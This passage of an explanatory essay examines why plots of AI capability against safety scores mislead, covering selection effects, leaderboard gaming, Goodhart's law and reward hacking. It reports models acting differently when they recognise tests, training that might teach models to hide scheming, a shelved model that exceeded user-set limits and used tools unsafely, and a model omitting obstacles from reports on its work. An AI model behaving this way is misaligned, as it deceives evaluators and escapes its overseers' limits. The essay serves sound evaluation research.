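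Mistakes about κ itself are less predictable. Haldane and Quah consider three kinds of bank that overrate their ability to steer output, including one that believes monetary policy can affect output permanently. When productivity falls, this bank stimulates the economy too much, output and inflation rise together, and the familiar Phillips curve reappears. Haldane and Quah suggest that mistaken beliefs of this kind could explain the curve in Phillips's own data, although they admit their model cannot explain the high inflation of the 1970s. McLeay and Tenreyro offer the simpler explanation that Phillips fitted his curve to data from 1861 to 1913, when Britain was on the gold standard, so the bias they describe would not have been present.

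In the AI example, the slope becomes positive again only if the developer is wrong about the sign of κ. Suppose the developer chooses x once and does not test again. Whether it believes κ is 0.25 or 1, it gives up 0.8 points of capability per unit of unexpected risk, and the slope is −0.75. If it believes κ is −0.5, so that stronger models are safer, it responds to bad test results by adding capability. It would then release Model A with a capability of 70 and a risk of 25, and Model C with a capability of 50 and a risk of −5 (a negative value that shows the limits of the straight-line equation). The slope would be +1.5, which has the right sign but is three times the true effect.

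### If the loss is not quadratic

The squared terms in the loss make the arithmetic easy, but they also imply that the developer dislikes a model that is too safe as much as one that is too dangerous. This makes some sense if extra safety means the developer could have released something more useful, but few developers would describe their aims this way.

The squared terms in the loss make the models fall on a straight line, but the slope is negative under a weaker assumption. If κ is positive and the loss rises smoothly as either risk or capability moves away from its target, the developer will never stop where both are too high, because lowering capability a little would bring both closer to their targets. It will also never stop where both are too low, because it could raise capability a little. The remaining models have too much risk and too little capability, or the reverse.

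Suppose instead that the developer doesn't mind a model being safer than necessary, so it holds back the dangerous ones as before and releases the rest as planned. If u follows a normal distribution, the slope is about −0.97, nearly twice as steep as under the quadratic loss. If the developer treats the tolerated risk as a ceiling, weakening a model just enough to get under it and otherwise keeping to the plan, the slope is about −0.23. In both cases, the models at full strength are the ones in which testing found no problem, so they are safer on average than the ones held back.

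### If several developers compete

A central bank is the only one setting monetary policy for its economy, but a plot of AI models includes the products of several companies that watch one another. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a well-known model, by Armstrong and colleagues, of a race between such companies. In the model, each firm can improve its chance of winning by cutting back on safety, and doing so encourages its rivals to cut back as well.

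Competition can change how much weight a developer gives to risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of rival AI laboratories, includes a "hazard externality", meaning that a disaster would harm everyone but each laboratory counts only its own share of the harm. In the example, a developer that counted only a quarter of the loss from risk would behave as if λ were 1 instead of 0.25. Without accidental variation, the slope would be −2. But the developer's response to risk would also be weaker, so accidental variation could more easily outweigh it. If v and u had equal variances, the slope would be about +0.16, compared with zero for the more careful developer. Less concern for safety can therefore make the plot more or less misleading.

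Developers also differ from each other. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which models companies that divide their resources between safety and performance, finds that under many conditions the more safety-conscious company will compromise less on safety to compete. Suppose two developers both follow the rule x = −u, and u has a standard deviation of 10 for each. One always aims 10 points above the common plan and the other 10 points below it. The slope within each developer's models is −0.5, but the more aggressive developer's models are on average both more capable and riskier, so the slope across the pooled models is exactly zero.

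Rivalry might also produce a negative slope without any developer trading capability against risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. If companies behaved the same way, less capable models would tend to be riskier because their developers took less care. However, the players were not companies, and unsafe development gave them a chance to catch up, which may not be true in the industry.

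Comparing models within each company removes lasting differences between companies but leaves each company's own trade-off in place. Wang and colleagues did this and found that the correlations between capability and safety varied in sign and averaged close to zero. The mixed signs could arise because companies follow different rules for this trade-off, but they could also be due to chance, since only a few dozen models were divided among the companies.

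## What happens when only selected models are observed

In the examples so far, developers responded to risk by changing their models. But a correlation can mislead even if nobody changes a model, because developers also choose which models to release, and observers see only those. Depending on how developers choose, the correlation among released models may be weaker or stronger than the correlation among all models, or have the opposite sign.

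This example uses invented release rules and a very large number of invented candidate models, all finished and without mitigation. Capability and risk are each normally distributed among the candidates and measured in standard deviations. ρ now stands for the correlation between capability and risk among all the candidates. In these units, ρ is also the slope of risk on capability, and it equals κ if the other causes of risk do not vary with capability.

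### A ceiling on risk

Suppose ρ is 0.6 and the developers release only the safer half of the candidates. The released models differ less in risk than the candidates did, so the part of that difference that is associated with capability is harder to detect. Statisticians call this range restriction.

To work out its size, write each candidate's capability as ρr + e, where e is whatever part of capability is unrelated to risk and has a variance of 1 − ρ². Choosing models by their risk leaves this relation intact, but it lowers the variance of r from 1 to a smaller number, v. The covariance between capability and risk drops to ρv, and the variance of capability drops to 1 − ρ² + ρ²v. The correlation among the released models is therefore

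ρ√v / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²v)

If the developers release only the safer half, v is 0.363 and the correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.41. If they release only the safest tenth, v is 0.169 and the correlation is 0.29. An observer would need about 20 models for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.6, but about 90 models for one of 0.29. A lenient ceiling that rejects only the riskiest tenth lowers the correlation much less, to 0.53.

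The slope shrinks as well, from 0.6 to 0.28 for the safer half and 0.14 for the safest tenth. If an observer instead tests only the more capable half of all candidates, the correlation is also 0.41, but the slope stays at 0.6 because an extra unit of capability adds the same risk among strong models as among weak ones. The slope is therefore a better guide than the correlation for someone who studies only the most advanced models. If developers have already screened those models for risk, however, the slope is no more reliable than the correlation.

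### Choosing on capability and risk together

Observing only models below a risk ceiling can hide a correlation between risk and another trait, but it cannot reverse the correlation or create one. Both effects are possible when the selection rule depends on both traits.

Suppose capability and risk are unrelated among the candidates, and the developers release the half with the highest values of capability minus risk. To be released, a candidate whose capability is one standard deviation below average has to be at least one standard deviation safer than average, while one whose capability is one standard deviation above average can be up to one standard deviation riskier. Among the released models, the more capable ones are therefore riskier on average, although capability has no effect on risk.

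The size of this false correlation follows from a convenient formula. For two traits with equal variances, the correlation is

(variance of the sum − variance of the difference) / (variance of the sum + variance of the difference)

Among the candidates, the sum and the difference of the two metrics have equal variances, so the correlation between the metrics is zero. The release rule cuts the variance of the difference to 0.363 of its former value and leaves the variance of the sum unchanged, so the correlation among released models is (1 − 0.363)/(1 + 0.363), or 0.47. If the developers released only the best tenth, the correlation would be 0.71.

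This is Berkson's paradox, named after Joseph Berkson, who described it among hospital patients in 1946. It is also called collider bias, because in a causal diagram the arrows from capability and risk collide at the decision to release.

The developer in the previous section also weighed capability against risk, but its plot sloped downward because it responded to a risky model by making it less capable. Here the models are already finished, and a developer keeps a risky one only if it is capable enough to make up for the danger, so the plot slopes upward. A company that adjusts some models and picks among others could produce an upward or downward slope.

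Graduate admissions are a real example. Researchers had found that scores on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a standard entrance test, barely correlated with admitted students' later success, and at least one had proposed dropping the test. In *Graduate Admission Variables and Future Success* (*Science*, 1975), the psychologist Robyn Dawes replied that the variables a university uses to admit students must have low correlations with success among those it admits.

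Khan explains why in *GRE utility for graduate school and conditioning on the dependent variable* by comparing two kinds of university. The most sought-after universities can require high grades and test scores, so their students differ little on either, and this range restriction hides the correlation. Many others admit applicants who are strong on one measure and weaker on the other, but few who are weak on both. Among their students, grades and test scores have a weak negative correlation.

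That negative correlation makes each measure look like a weaker predictor. If two equally good predictors correlate at q with each other and together explain a share R² of the variance in success, each one alone correlates with success at √(R²(1 + q)/2). As an extreme example, suppose success depends entirely on the sum of grades and test score, and the two are unrelated among applicants. Each then has a correlation of 0.71 with success among all applicants. If the university admits the half with the highest sums, q is −0.47 among those admitted, and each measure's correlation with success falls to 0.52. If it admits the highest tenth, the correlation falls to 0.38. A critic could use that figure to argue against the test, even though grades and test scores together predict success perfectly.

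Dawes thought it was nearly impossible to check the admission criteria properly. Following the careers of rejected applicants would not help, because rejection itself could have changed how they turned out. The alternative was to admit some applicants without using the criteria, preferably at random.

AI developers are in a better position than universities because they can run the same safety tests on the models they reject as on those they release. But nobody can observe how much harm a rejected model would have done in use. A complete set of test scores would therefore remove the selection problem for s but not entirely for r.

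### Holding back models that are both capable and risky

A developer might worry most about models that combine high capability with high risk. Suppose it withholds the half of its candidates with the highest values of capability plus risk, and ρ is 0.3. Before selection, the sum has a variance of 2.6 and the difference has a variance of 1.4. The rule reduces the first to 0.94 and leaves the second unchanged, so the correlation among the released models is

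(0.94 − 1.4)/(0.94 + 1.4) = −0.19

The more capable released models are safer on average, although the more capable candidates were riskier. If the correlation between capability and risk is positive but below 0.47 among all candidates, withholding half of them in this way makes it negative among the released models. If capability has no effect on risk, the correlation among released models is −0.47.

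The next table applies all three rules to the same candidates, with ρ at 0.3.

| Which models the developers release | Correlation when they release half | Correlation when they release nine tenths |
|---|---|---|
| Those with the lowest risk | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Those with the highest capability minus risk | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Those with the lowest capability plus risk | −0.19 | 0.14 |

An observer would need to know why the developers held models back, not just how many, to tell whether the correlation on the plot is too high or too low. Statistical corrections also depend on this kind of information or on assumptions that replace it.

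### A model missing from the record

In September 2026, OpenAI gave outsiders a rare look at a model it had decided not to release. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that, in internal testing, the new model was better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It could keep pursuing a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that was unsafe. It also explained its actions less reliably.

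An observer who studied only released models would have seen a different pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported results from a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. On that comparison, the more capable model was also the safer one. GPT-6.1 Astra would have pointed in the other direction, but outsiders cannot plot its results. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the original Wall Street Journal report did not identify them.

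It is hard to tell which release rule OpenAI followed, because its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits both a ceiling on risk and a rule that weighs capability against risk. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which sounds like a ceiling. But Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, also quotes Jain as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". If OpenAI would have accepted the same faults in exchange for a larger gain in capability, its rule was closer to capability minus risk. A ceiling would weaken the correlation among released models, while a capability-minus-risk rule would push it upward.

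OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported on 17 November that it was meant to be the company's most capable model for complex professional work. OpenAI had also cut off its most capable systems' internet access and resumed training them after a brief pause. According to the company's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

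The public record therefore goes from GPT-6 Astra to a more capable model with similar results on most of these tests. It would look worse if it included GPT-6.1 Astra, which came between them. But the gap may not be purely the result of selection, because OpenAI had planned to investigate what went wrong and keep refining the underlying model for later versions of GPT-6. If that work produced GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI replaced a risky point on the plot with a mitigated one, which is the kind of control described earlier. Outsiders would need the test results for both models, and an account of what changed between them, to distinguish selection from control.

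Free Press Journal calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. If developers seldom withhold a nearly finished model, the better guide is the table's right-hand column, where they release nine tenths of their models and this selection changes the correlation only moderately. But developers also discard many versions of a model before anyone outside the company hears of them.

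### Picking the best of many versions

Suppose a developer has ten equally capable versions of a model, whose true safety varies with a standard deviation of 1. The developer tests each version once. The random choice of test requests adds noise with the same standard deviation, so noise accounts for half the variance in the scores. The developer then releases the version with the highest safety score.

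The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, so the winner's score is on average 2.18 above the mean. Noise makes up half the variance, so on average half of this lead is luck. On average, the winner's true safety is 1.09 above the mean, and its score would fall to that level if the developer tested it again on fresh requests.

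The developer was still right to pick the top-scoring version, which is safer than a typical one. But the published score is harder for an observer to interpret, because it overstates the model's safety, and even the real gain came from choosing among versions rather than from capability.

If every developer picked from ten versions, all the scores would rise by about the same amount and the correlation with capability need not change. But suppose a large company with a very capable model tests ten versions, while a small company with a weaker model tests one. Even if capability has no effect on safety, the stronger model's safety score will be 2.18 higher on average, and its true safety will be 1.09 higher on average.

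### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best evidence about this practice comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which ranks models by how much people like their answers, not by safety. Users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and found that some companies were testing several versions privately and publishing only one.

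Meta had the most private versions on the site. In March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, it had 27, or 43 counting those on a separate leaderboard for image tasks. Google had 10 in the first three months of that year. The later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names Meta in its abstract, but it adds that the provider with 27 private versions then published a model that took second place. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor on the same leaderboard, as they disclose in the paper.

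Arena denied favouring certain companies, saying that any provider could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that larger companies submit more models because they develop more. That may answer the complaint about fairness, but picking the best version distorts comparisons between large and small companies when the large ones submit more models.

In its first reply, Arena also said that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, so companies cannot simply report the highest score they received in testing. The programmer Simon Willison objected that a company can still release whichever version scored best.

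To see how much a company could gain, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Arena replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference between them was ordinary noise. Arena is correct, since the usual 95% intervals, if those were used, would mean each rating had a standard error of about 11 points, which makes a gap of 17 unremarkable. But a company that can choose the higher of two ratings still benefits from that noise.

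The two sides disagree more about the effect of testing many versions. In the simulation by Singh and colleagues, a company that tested 20 versions raised its best rating by about 50 points. Their summary of findings instead gives about 100 points for ten versions, which may come from an earlier simulation. Arena put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

Much of this gap comes from what each side counts as a gain. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending Arena, simulates identical versions, so any gain is luck. It argues that Singh and colleagues mix this luck with real differences between versions, and that gains from real differences are not a problem because helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job.

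A rough calculation suggests that the two figures are compatible. The highest of 50 random draws averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 11 points from luck alone implies noise with a standard deviation of about 5. The highest of 20 averages 1.87, so a gain of 50 points implies a total spread of about 27. If both numbers are right, fewer than 2 of the 50 points come from luck, and the rest come from real differences in how much voters like the versions. If the noise is instead 11 points, as in Cohere's experiment, about 8 come from luck. However, the spread of 27 was built into the simulation, and Arena called the spread in the original simulation arbitrary.

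Arena's distinction between real and lucky gains is useful to a company choosing a model, but less useful to someone correlating ratings with another trait. If companies with more capable models also test more versions, the real gains distort the correlation as much as the lucky ones, because capability doesn't cause either kind.

Arena also pointed out that luck affects a released model's rating less as new users vote on it. If a company tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena plans to mark the released model's rating as provisional until the model has received 2,000 fresh votes. A safety score that a developer publishes once, at release, stays inflated unless someone tests the model again on new requests.

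### Luck without private versions

Picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the winner's score even if nobody hides anything. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated what the prize is worth. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this inflation for the top-ranked models on 14 capability benchmarks by repeatedly drawing random subsets of the test tasks and ranking the models again. Their estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points.

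On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the top two of 173 models tied at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated that luck inflated this score by about 0.9 points, and they could not clearly separate the top 13 models. The best score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation. Keeping the test private does not help, because the luck comes from the limited number of tasks. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

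An error of one point can decide which model ranks first, but it hardly affects a correlation across models whose scores differ by tens of points. The error matters more when the observer has only a few models with similar scores, or when some companies have had many more chances than others to get a high score.

Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the second situation in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*. They proved that a company can improve its chance of coming first by submitting copies of a model, provided the model has a realistic but uncertain chance of winning. They call this a lottery-ticket effect, since each copy receives its own votes and so has another chance to be lucky. Every copy in their analysis is public, unlike in the practice that Singh and colleagues criticised. The bias arises because only the company's best result counts. An observer who plots only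 each company's highest-scoring model makes the same selection.

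## How tuning weakens the link between a metric and the risk

Tuning a model to a safety metric can improve the score more than it reduces the risk. A thermostat can go wrong in a similar way. It normally hides the effect of the weather by keeping the room at the temperature it displays. But if someone leaves a lamp on next to the sensor, the display still reads 20 degrees while the room gets cold.

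The two invented models have capabilities of 40 and 80, and their risks were 20 and 40 before mitigation. The developer again works on each model until its score falls to 10. This time, half of each reduction in score comes from training on requests that closely resemble the test's, which doesn't reduce the risk from other dangerous requests. The weaker model's score falls by 10, but its risk falls by only 5, to 15. The stronger model's score falls by 30 and its risk by 15, to 25.

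The observer's plot is flat, as it was under perfect control. But under perfect control a customer could trust the low scores. Here the scores understate the risk of both models, especially the stronger one.

### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) reports that central banks in several countries tried to control inflation in the early 1970s by targeting a monetary statistic that had a stable relationship with it, and that in most cases the relationship then broke down. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart drew the general lesson that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes" (quoted in a footnote to *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The better-known wording, about measures that become targets,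 came later.

In 1976, Robert Lucas, another economist, published a related criticism of economists who used relationships estimated from data under one policy to predict the effects of another. He objected that people consider policy when they make decisions, so a new policy changes their behaviour, which changes the estimated relationship. The standard example is the Phillips curve. A government might conclude from past data that higher inflation would lower unemployment, but if workers and firms came to expect the inflation and adjusted their wages and prices, the past relationship would no longer hold.

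The economist Scott Sumner, in *Goodhart’s Law and NGDP targeting*, calls Goodhart's law "sort of a humorous riff on the Lucas Critique". The two overlap, but they differ in scope. Under Goodhart's law, a statistic becomes a poor guide when somebody tries to control it. The Lucas critique applies to any change of policy, even if nobody targets the statistic and it remains perfectly accurate. The Lucas critique is also less pessimistic, since it allows predictions based on whatever does not change with policy.

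The Lucas critique implies that a correlation between capability and risk observed under light safeguards may not hold after developers switch to heavy ones, even if the tests measure risk without error. If the developers also train their models to pass those tests, the scores may no longer measure risk well, which is Goodhart's law.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways that pursuing a metric can weaken its link to the goal. They acknowledge that their categories don't exactly match what Goodhart had in mind, but the distinctions matter when interpreting a safety score. Some effects only make the metric less informative, so a better score still means a safer model on average, though by less than it seems. Others can make the metric misleading, so that a better score comes with no improvement in safety or even with more risk. The safety examples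 that follow are illustrations.

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary error in the metric, such as the luck that made up half of the winner's lead in the example of the ten versions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula. If true safety and error are independent and normally distributed, a model whose score is M points above average is on average safer than average by

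M × (variance of true safety) / (variance of true safety + variance of error)

The fraction is never negative, so this kind of error weakens a metric without reversing its meaning.

Tuning also weakens the correlation an observer sees between capability and the metric's score. If the metric's error is unrelated to capability, this correlation equals the correlation between capability and risk multiplied by the correlation between risk and the score. For example, if capability and risk correlate at 0.6 and the score correlates with risk at 0.9, the observer sees a correlation of 0.54 and needs about 25 models for an 80% chance of detecting it. If tuning lowers the score's correlation with risk to 0.4, the observed correlation falls to 0.24 and the observer needs about 135 models.

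In extremal Goodhart, tuning pushes the metric into a range where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. Similarly, suppose that models which refuse more of a test's dangerous requests are usually safer. If a developer tunes a model to refuse 99.9% of those requests, it might learn to refuse anything that mentions poison. The model would do very well on the test, but it could cause more harm than a model with a lower score because it would turn away a parent whose child has just swallowed bleach.

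The effect of causal Goodhart depends on what the developer changes. Training a model to consider what a request might be for could lower both its failure rate and its risk. If every developer did this, the models would no longer differ in that respect, and the remaining differences in their scores would be less informative about their risk. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this need not make the outcome worse. But a developer can also improve the metric without changing the risk. For example, a company that counts users' reports of harm could make the report button harder to find, and another could add a filter that recognises the questions in a published test.

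Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with different goals. A regulator that wants safe models might allow a model's release if its failure rate is below 1%. If the developer mainly wants to release the model, it will look for the easiest way to get below 1%, which may not be the way that reduces risk most. The metric can then be very misleading, because someone is actively looking for ways to improve it without achieving the regulator's goal.

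Under pressure to meet a target for shorter emergency department waits, some English hospitals in the 2000s kept patients queuing in ambulances, cancelled operations to free up staff, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Thomas and Uminsky report that official figures showed 90% of emergency patients being seen within four hours, but only 69% of surveyed patients said they were. Some patients may have misjudged their wait, but that would hardly explain a 21-point gap. Neither figure shows whether waits were shorter than before the target.

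### Scores that rise while quality falls

The most detailed measurements of this problem come from reward models. A reward model scores answers to predict which of two a person would prefer, and developers train language models to produce answers that score highly. The score is the metric, and what people actually want is the goal.

Gao and colleagues needed to measure the goal many times, which would have been expensive with real people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then used the results to train and check smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Finally, they tuned a language model to a smaller reward model's scores and tracked how the large reward model's scores changed.

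At first both scores rose. Then the large model's score began to fall while the small one's went on rising. When the tuning consisted of generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score, the large model's score followed the formula

d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model, α is the rate of improvement at the start, and β is how quickly further tuning does damage. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so a better metric could withstand more tuning.

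Ordinary error cannot explain the fall, because under the earlier formula a higher score always means higher quality on average. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart, because their models were not powerful enough to manipulate the metric. The experiment also leaves out any difference between the large reward model's scores and real people's judgments, so it may understate the problem.

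A worked example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) helps explain how a good metric can become unreliable. A model gives one of three answers to a prompt, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% a spurious feature, which only the third answer has, at full strength. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest reward. But the untuned model rarely gives that answer, so reward and acceptability still have a correlation of about 0.8 across its output.

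Tuning with strength k multiplies each answer's probability by e^(k × reward), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one.

| Strength of tuning (k) | Probability of the worst answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.82 |
| 50 | 86% | 0.47 |

Moderate tuning mostly replaces the second answer with the first, which is an improvement. Strong tuning favours the third answer. Someone who checked the metric before tuning, or even after moderate tuning, would have found nothing wrong.

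The same rise and fall also appears in newer systems. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports it for several training methods and for choosing among answers without any training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues found it in training with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on medical questions, using a cheap AI model as the judge. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one, about 20 times as expensive, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions.

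Both judges' scores rose for about 240 steps. The stronger judge's score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while the weaker judge's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Yang and colleagues suspect shortcuts such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary, which satisfies a criterion like "well-organized" whatever the answer says. The stronger judge can also make mistakes, but if it were only harsher than the weaker one by a fixed amount, both scores would have kept rising. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison alone cannot rule out a judge whose errors change as the model does.

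If a metric is poor enough, tuning a model to it may not improve true performance even at the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) rewarded a legal reasoning model for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the model's reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, but a measure of its true performance stayed close to zero, as did the correlation between the two.

In all of these experiments, which concern answer quality, researchers could compare the metric with something closer to the goal. But developers who tune a model to a safety metric have no direct measure of the harm the model will cause.

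### Models that recognise a test

A safety test measures how a model behaves during the test, while risk depends on how it behaves in use. The model may behave differently in the two situations if it can tell them apart, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to judge which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the commercial families (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's), but each of these trends rests on only a few models.

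A model that can recognise tests when asked may not think about them unprompted, or act on that recognition. But models sometimes raise the subject themselves. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that explicit mentions of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model may also recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined differed detectably between test prompts and real ones.

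The best evidence that awareness changes behaviour comes from an experiment described in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, trained versions of the models o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against covert actions, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. They then tested the models in more than 180 situations that differed from those in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

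On a separate test, with conversations representative of real use, deception fell much less, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the methods differ too much for a direct comparison and says it does not fully understand the discrepancy. One possible reason is that the models became more aware of being tested after this training, as they also did after ordinary training for capability. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the models' written reasoning, and decreased when they added such thoughts.

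A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how awareness can contaminate a correlation. Suppose a weaker model misbehaves in 10% of cases in real use and a stronger one in 14%. When either recognises a test, it misbehaves in only 2% of cases. The weaker model recognises 20% of tests and the stronger one 80%. Their measured failure rates are

weaker model: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%

stronger model: 0.2 × 14% + 0.8 × 2% = 4.4%

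The stronger model looks about twice as safe but is more dangerous in use. This error grows with capability, unlike ordinary error, so it can reverse the sign of the observer's correlation. More test requests of the same kind would not correct this.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety scores can become "optimistic upper bounds" if models behave better when they notice a test. Scores can also make a model look less safe than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model might behave worse in a simulation because it realises its actions have no consequences. To correct a score, an observer would therefore need to know both how common awareness is and how it affects behaviour.

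Tuning can weaken the link between a metric and the risk even if neither the developer nor the model intends it. If training rewards good behaviour only in situations that resemble tests, the model may learn to behave well mainly in those situations. OpenAI points out that training that removes scheming looks the same from the outside as training that only teaches a model to hide it. Monitors, which watch a model's reasoning or actions for signs of misbehaviour, can become less reliable in the same way if developers train models against them.

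### Developers who specialise in known tests

Scores can also mislead even when the improvement on the test is real. Suppose a model poses 20 units of risk in cyberattacks and 20 in medical advice, and the only published test covers cyberattacks. The developer has 10 units of effort available. In either area, the first 5 units of effort each remove 2 units of risk, and the next 5 each remove 1.

If the developer divides its effort equally, the risk in each area falls to 10, for a total of 20. If it puts all its effort into reducing cyberattack risk, that risk falls to 5, but the risk from medical advice stays at 20, for a total of 25. Both models are safer than they were before tuning, but the specialised model gets the better score, 5 instead of 10, even though it poses more total risk.

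*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem as a game. An evaluator announces how it will score models, a developer chooses which model to build, and the evaluator then publishes the score. The paper proves that if the evaluator does not know every task that matters, no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee that the developer builds the best model for society.

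Their remedy is to keep the tasks hidden and draw from them at random. A developer that cannot predict the test has to prepare for whatever it thinks might come up. In the example, if it considered both areas equally likely, it would divide its effort equally. The evaluator would not need a medical test, as long as the developer believed there might be one. If the developer correctly guessed that there was none, hiding the tasks would achieve nothing.

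The benefit wears off as developers see more of the tasks. In the model of Truong and colleagues, testing on more tasks in each round makes the scores more precise but also reveals more about what the evaluator tends to ask. The evaluator can make up for this by finding out what its tests miss, for example from users' complaints, and adding new tasks. The worst combination is publishing everything and rarely updating the tests. Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks operate this way by default.

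A simulation tested these results using 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge benchmark. The evaluator had tasks for only four of the eight skills that mattered. Randomised tests led to better models than published tests did if the developer knew about enough of the other four skills and had enough tasks of its own. This is evidence about what a rational developer would do under the game's assumptions, not about what AI companies have done.

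Randomness helped in a real training run too. Yang and colleagues left out a random part of each rubric at every step to keep the model from relying on any one criterion. Without this, the model's score from the stronger judge on the science questions fell 21.5 points from its peak. With about half of the criteria left out, it still fell 16.4 points.

### When tuning to a metric also lowers the risk

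Developers should still pay attention to safety metrics, and better scores can reflect real improvement. In the experiments by Gao and by Yang, quality improved before it declined. After OpenAI's anti-scheming training, deception fell by more than half on the test based on realistic conversations, which the training did not target, though awareness of being tested may account for part of the drop. A metric can also lose much of its correlation with the goal while performance on the goal keeps improving.

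Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a metric equal to the goal plus an error. They represent tuning as looking only at cases where the metric exceeds some threshold, then raise the threshold without limit. They prove that if the goal and the error are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation between metric and goal shrinks to zero, but the average value of the goal rises without limit. They call this benign Goodhart.

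With finite thresholds, the correlation falls, as it did among the admitted students in the earlier example, but average safety rises. Suppose true safety and error are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1.

| Models considered | Correlation between score and true safety | Average true safety |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 0 |
| Top tenth by score | 0.38 | 1.24 |
| Top hundredth by score | 0.30 | 1.88 |

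The models in the last row are by far the safest, but their scores are the least useful for judging which of them are safer. A customer would do well to choose from this group, but the scores provide little information about whether risk varies with capability within it.

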